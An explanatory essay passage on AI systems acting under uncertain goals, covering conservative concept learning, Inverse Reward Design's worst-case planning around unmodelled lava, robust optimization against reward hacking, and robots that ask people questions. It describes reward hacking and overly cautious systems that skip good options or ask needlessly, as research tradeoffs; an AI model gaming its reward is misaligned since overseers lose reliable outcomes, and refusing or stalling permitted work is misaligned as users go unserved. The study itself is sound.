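Listing prohibitions one at a time can also leave dangers out. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of an AI that is shown five burritos and five other things, then asked for a new burrito that is safe to eat. If the AI learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, that rule won't exclude poisonous burritos. Adding an example with botulinum toxin may teach the AI to avoid botulinum but not ricin, and adding one with ricin may still not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine.

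Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should instead learn a concept that is simple and includes as little as possible. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept, and 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" is simple but includes numbers far larger than any in the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative, and "primes from 3 to 19" is more conservative still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" includes the least, but it isn't simple, and an AI that learned the concept of a burrito this way could never make a new one.

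Yudkowsky wants the AI to stay close to known examples because they may be ambiguous in ways that nobody has noticed. This resembles the size principle, but the reason is different, and it applies however the examples were produced.

Commenters on the essay suggested that a conservative concept might just be a classifier with a heavy penalty for wrongly including items. If that penalty is a hundred times the penalty for wrongly leaving an item out, a system should include only items it is more than 99% sure about. An assistant who thinks there is a 91% chance that a pear is acceptable would leave pears out without believing that the customer dislikes them. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier tries to avoid false positives, so a useful proposal has to specify how.

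The essay applies the same idea to plans. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build a burrito with nanomachines, because people usually make burritos by cooking. If an unusual step seemed much better, the system could ask the user first. Conservative planning addresses a danger that a narrow goal does not, because the goal "a burrito like these five" doesn't limit how the system gets one.

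A conservative system passes over new methods that would have been better. It also needs some way to measure similarity, and because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one, the measure has to cover ingredients as well as appearance. Yudkowsky also warns that a powerful system searching for the best option within a conservative concept might find a dangerous one that the concept happened to include. The essay offers no algorithm, and it remains unclear whether "conservative" refers to one definite kind of concept.

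### Treating a stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) puts a similar caution into a working program. In its example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She tells it to prefer dirt paths to grass, but she doesn't think of lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive into lava, because it in effect treats her list of things to avoid as complete.

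The program treats the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she chose one that works well in the places she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × the true reward of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training)

Here β describes how good Alice is at designing reward functions. The training world had no lava, so a reward function that punishes lava would have led to the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. Her silence about lava is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind it, and the program allows for both possibilities.

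The robot then needs a way to act on that uncertainty. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth 10, 0 or −10 points, and crossing the square would avoid a detour that loses 1 point. Crossing gains 1 point on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward goes through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. Crossing could leave it 9 points worse off than taking the detour, so it goes round.

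Maximising expected reward fails in this example partly because the robot believes a strange substance is no more likely to be terrible than wonderful. If it gave −10 a probability of one half, and 0 and 10 a quarter each, crossing would lose 1.5 points on average, so the robot would go round even without planning for the worst case. Planning for the worst case protects the robot when nobody has thought carefully about these probabilities.

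In simulated worlds where lava covered 5% of the ground, the cautious robot ran into lava much less often than the literal robot did. This held even when the cautious robot had no lava sensor and received only raw measurements that differed from those of familiar ground. Both robots did less well when the designer's reward relied on a program that classified each square as a known type of terrain, partly because the program could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot did less well because it had to reason from these classifications instead of the raw measurements, making it harder to find reward functions that fitted the behaviour and to judge how uncertain to be about them.

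The main drawback is that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of "a giant pot of gold". In the shop, an assistant who planned for the worst case would never buy the banana, even if he was 99.9% sure that the customer would like it. The method also depends on the list of possible reward functions. If none of them penalises lava, the worst case won't account for it. If the list includes enough strange ones, almost any action scores terribly under some of them.

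Planning for the worst case also needs a point of comparison, because rewards have no natural zero. If the designer fixes the value of one action at zero under every candidate reward function, the robot will choose that action unless another is better under all of them. For instance, setting the starting position to zero makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. In one set of tests, the best comparison was the robot's average behaviour in training, probably because the test worlds were so similar to the training one. The designer therefore has to choose a cautious default that suits the setting, since staying put would be a poor choice for a car on a motorway.

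Later work has kept the idea but changed how it limits the worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a stated reward and some existing behaviour that people already accept. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the stated one wherever that behaviour goes, and train the system for the worst reward that fits this assumption. If g is how much the new behaviour gains in stated reward, and D measures how far it departs from the existing behaviour, they prove that

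true improvement ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²)

with both rewards measured in standard deviations. For example, suppose g is 1 and D is 5. If r is 0.9, the guaranteed improvement is 0.03, so the new behaviour is just worth adopting. If r is 0.7, the true result could be worse than the existing behaviour by 0.73, and the system should leave things as they are. In places where the existing behaviour never goes, the assumption says nothing about the true reward, so the worst case has no limit.

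In five test environments, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that only penalised departures from existing behaviour. But someone still has to choose r. A low value makes the system robust and unlikely to change anything, while a high value makes it rely on the stated reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related form of hedging to language models by adjusting how strongly an imperfect reward function influences the choice of answer.

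### Asking the person

A system that can't tell which goal is right can often ask. The value of a question depends on what the system believes, which is another reason to avoid false confidence. Suppose the assistant, before buying anything, can ask the customer whether a banana would do. If he thinks "fruit" is 91% likely and a mistake loses 20 points, the answer is worth about 2.7 points. If he applies the size principle, the probability falls to 13.5% and the answer is worth only 0.7 points. After five apples, it is worth 0.05.

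The earlier customer mostly repeats her last purchase out of habit, so after three identical purchases the right probability for "fruit" is about 70%, and asking is worth 3.5 points. An assistant who mistook the purchases for three separate choices would value the question at 0.7 points, so he wouldn't ask if interrupting her meant losing 1 point. Each further habitual purchase would make him less likely to discover his mistake.

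Shah and colleagues built a robot that learns the rules of a task by attempting it and asking whether the result was acceptable. It assigns a probability to each possible rule and chooses an attempt that it estimates is about as likely to be right as wrong. In their example, the robot assigns a 70% probability to a rule that only requires it to put out a bowl, and 30% to a rule that requires a plate first. If it can't ask, it puts out the plate and then the bowl, because that satisfies both rules. It acts on the narrow rule even though it assigns the broad one a higher probability, so it may do unnecessary work. If it can ask, it puts out only the bowl and asks whether that was acceptable.

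They compared this with learning from demonstrations alone, using 200 simulated tasks for each number of questions from one to six. Every version received the same total number of examples. The robot that asked ended up about as confident as the one that only watched, but its beliefs were closer to the true rule, and its advantage grew with the number of examples. A robot that tried random actions and asked about those did worse than one that chose its questions well.

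In a further study, 27 people each taught a real robot to lay a table by giving two demonstrations and answering three questions. The robot then laid the table three times for each person, correctly each time. The rule it considered most probable was exactly right for only 16 of the 27 people, so it often acted correctly on a slightly wrong belief. The study shows that the method works with real people, but not how much the questions contributed, because there was no comparison group that gave only demonstrations. As with the tabletop tasks in Rational Inverse Reasoning, a robot with too strict a rule could still pass this test.

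The 71 demonstrations of table-laying didn't show whether the spoon could be laid before the fork. A robot could have found out in one attempt by laying the spoon first and asking whether that was all right, if the person answered reliably. Shah and colleagues assumed that people always answered correctly, which is reasonable for a dinner table but less so for a long plan whose effects are hard to see.

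Asking also takes up people's time. In "knows what it knows" learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, a system answers only when all its remaining plausible hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a person. For simple problems, the number of questions has a guaranteed limit, and the system makes no serious errors if one of its hypotheses is right. For more complicated problems, the system can need an impractical number of questions. An assistant who worked this way would ask about the banana even if only one far-fetched theory about the customer ruled it out, and would buy nothing if nobody was there to answer.

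A system can avoid many of these needless questions and refusals by asking only when the answer is worth the interruption, as the open-ended goal-inference robot of 2025 does. This works only as well as the system's probabilities, so it needs beliefs that haven't been narrowed for the sake of safety. The way it asks also matters, because a robot can safely find out whether the spoon may go down first by trying it, but it has to ask about a nut allergy in words and wait for the answer.
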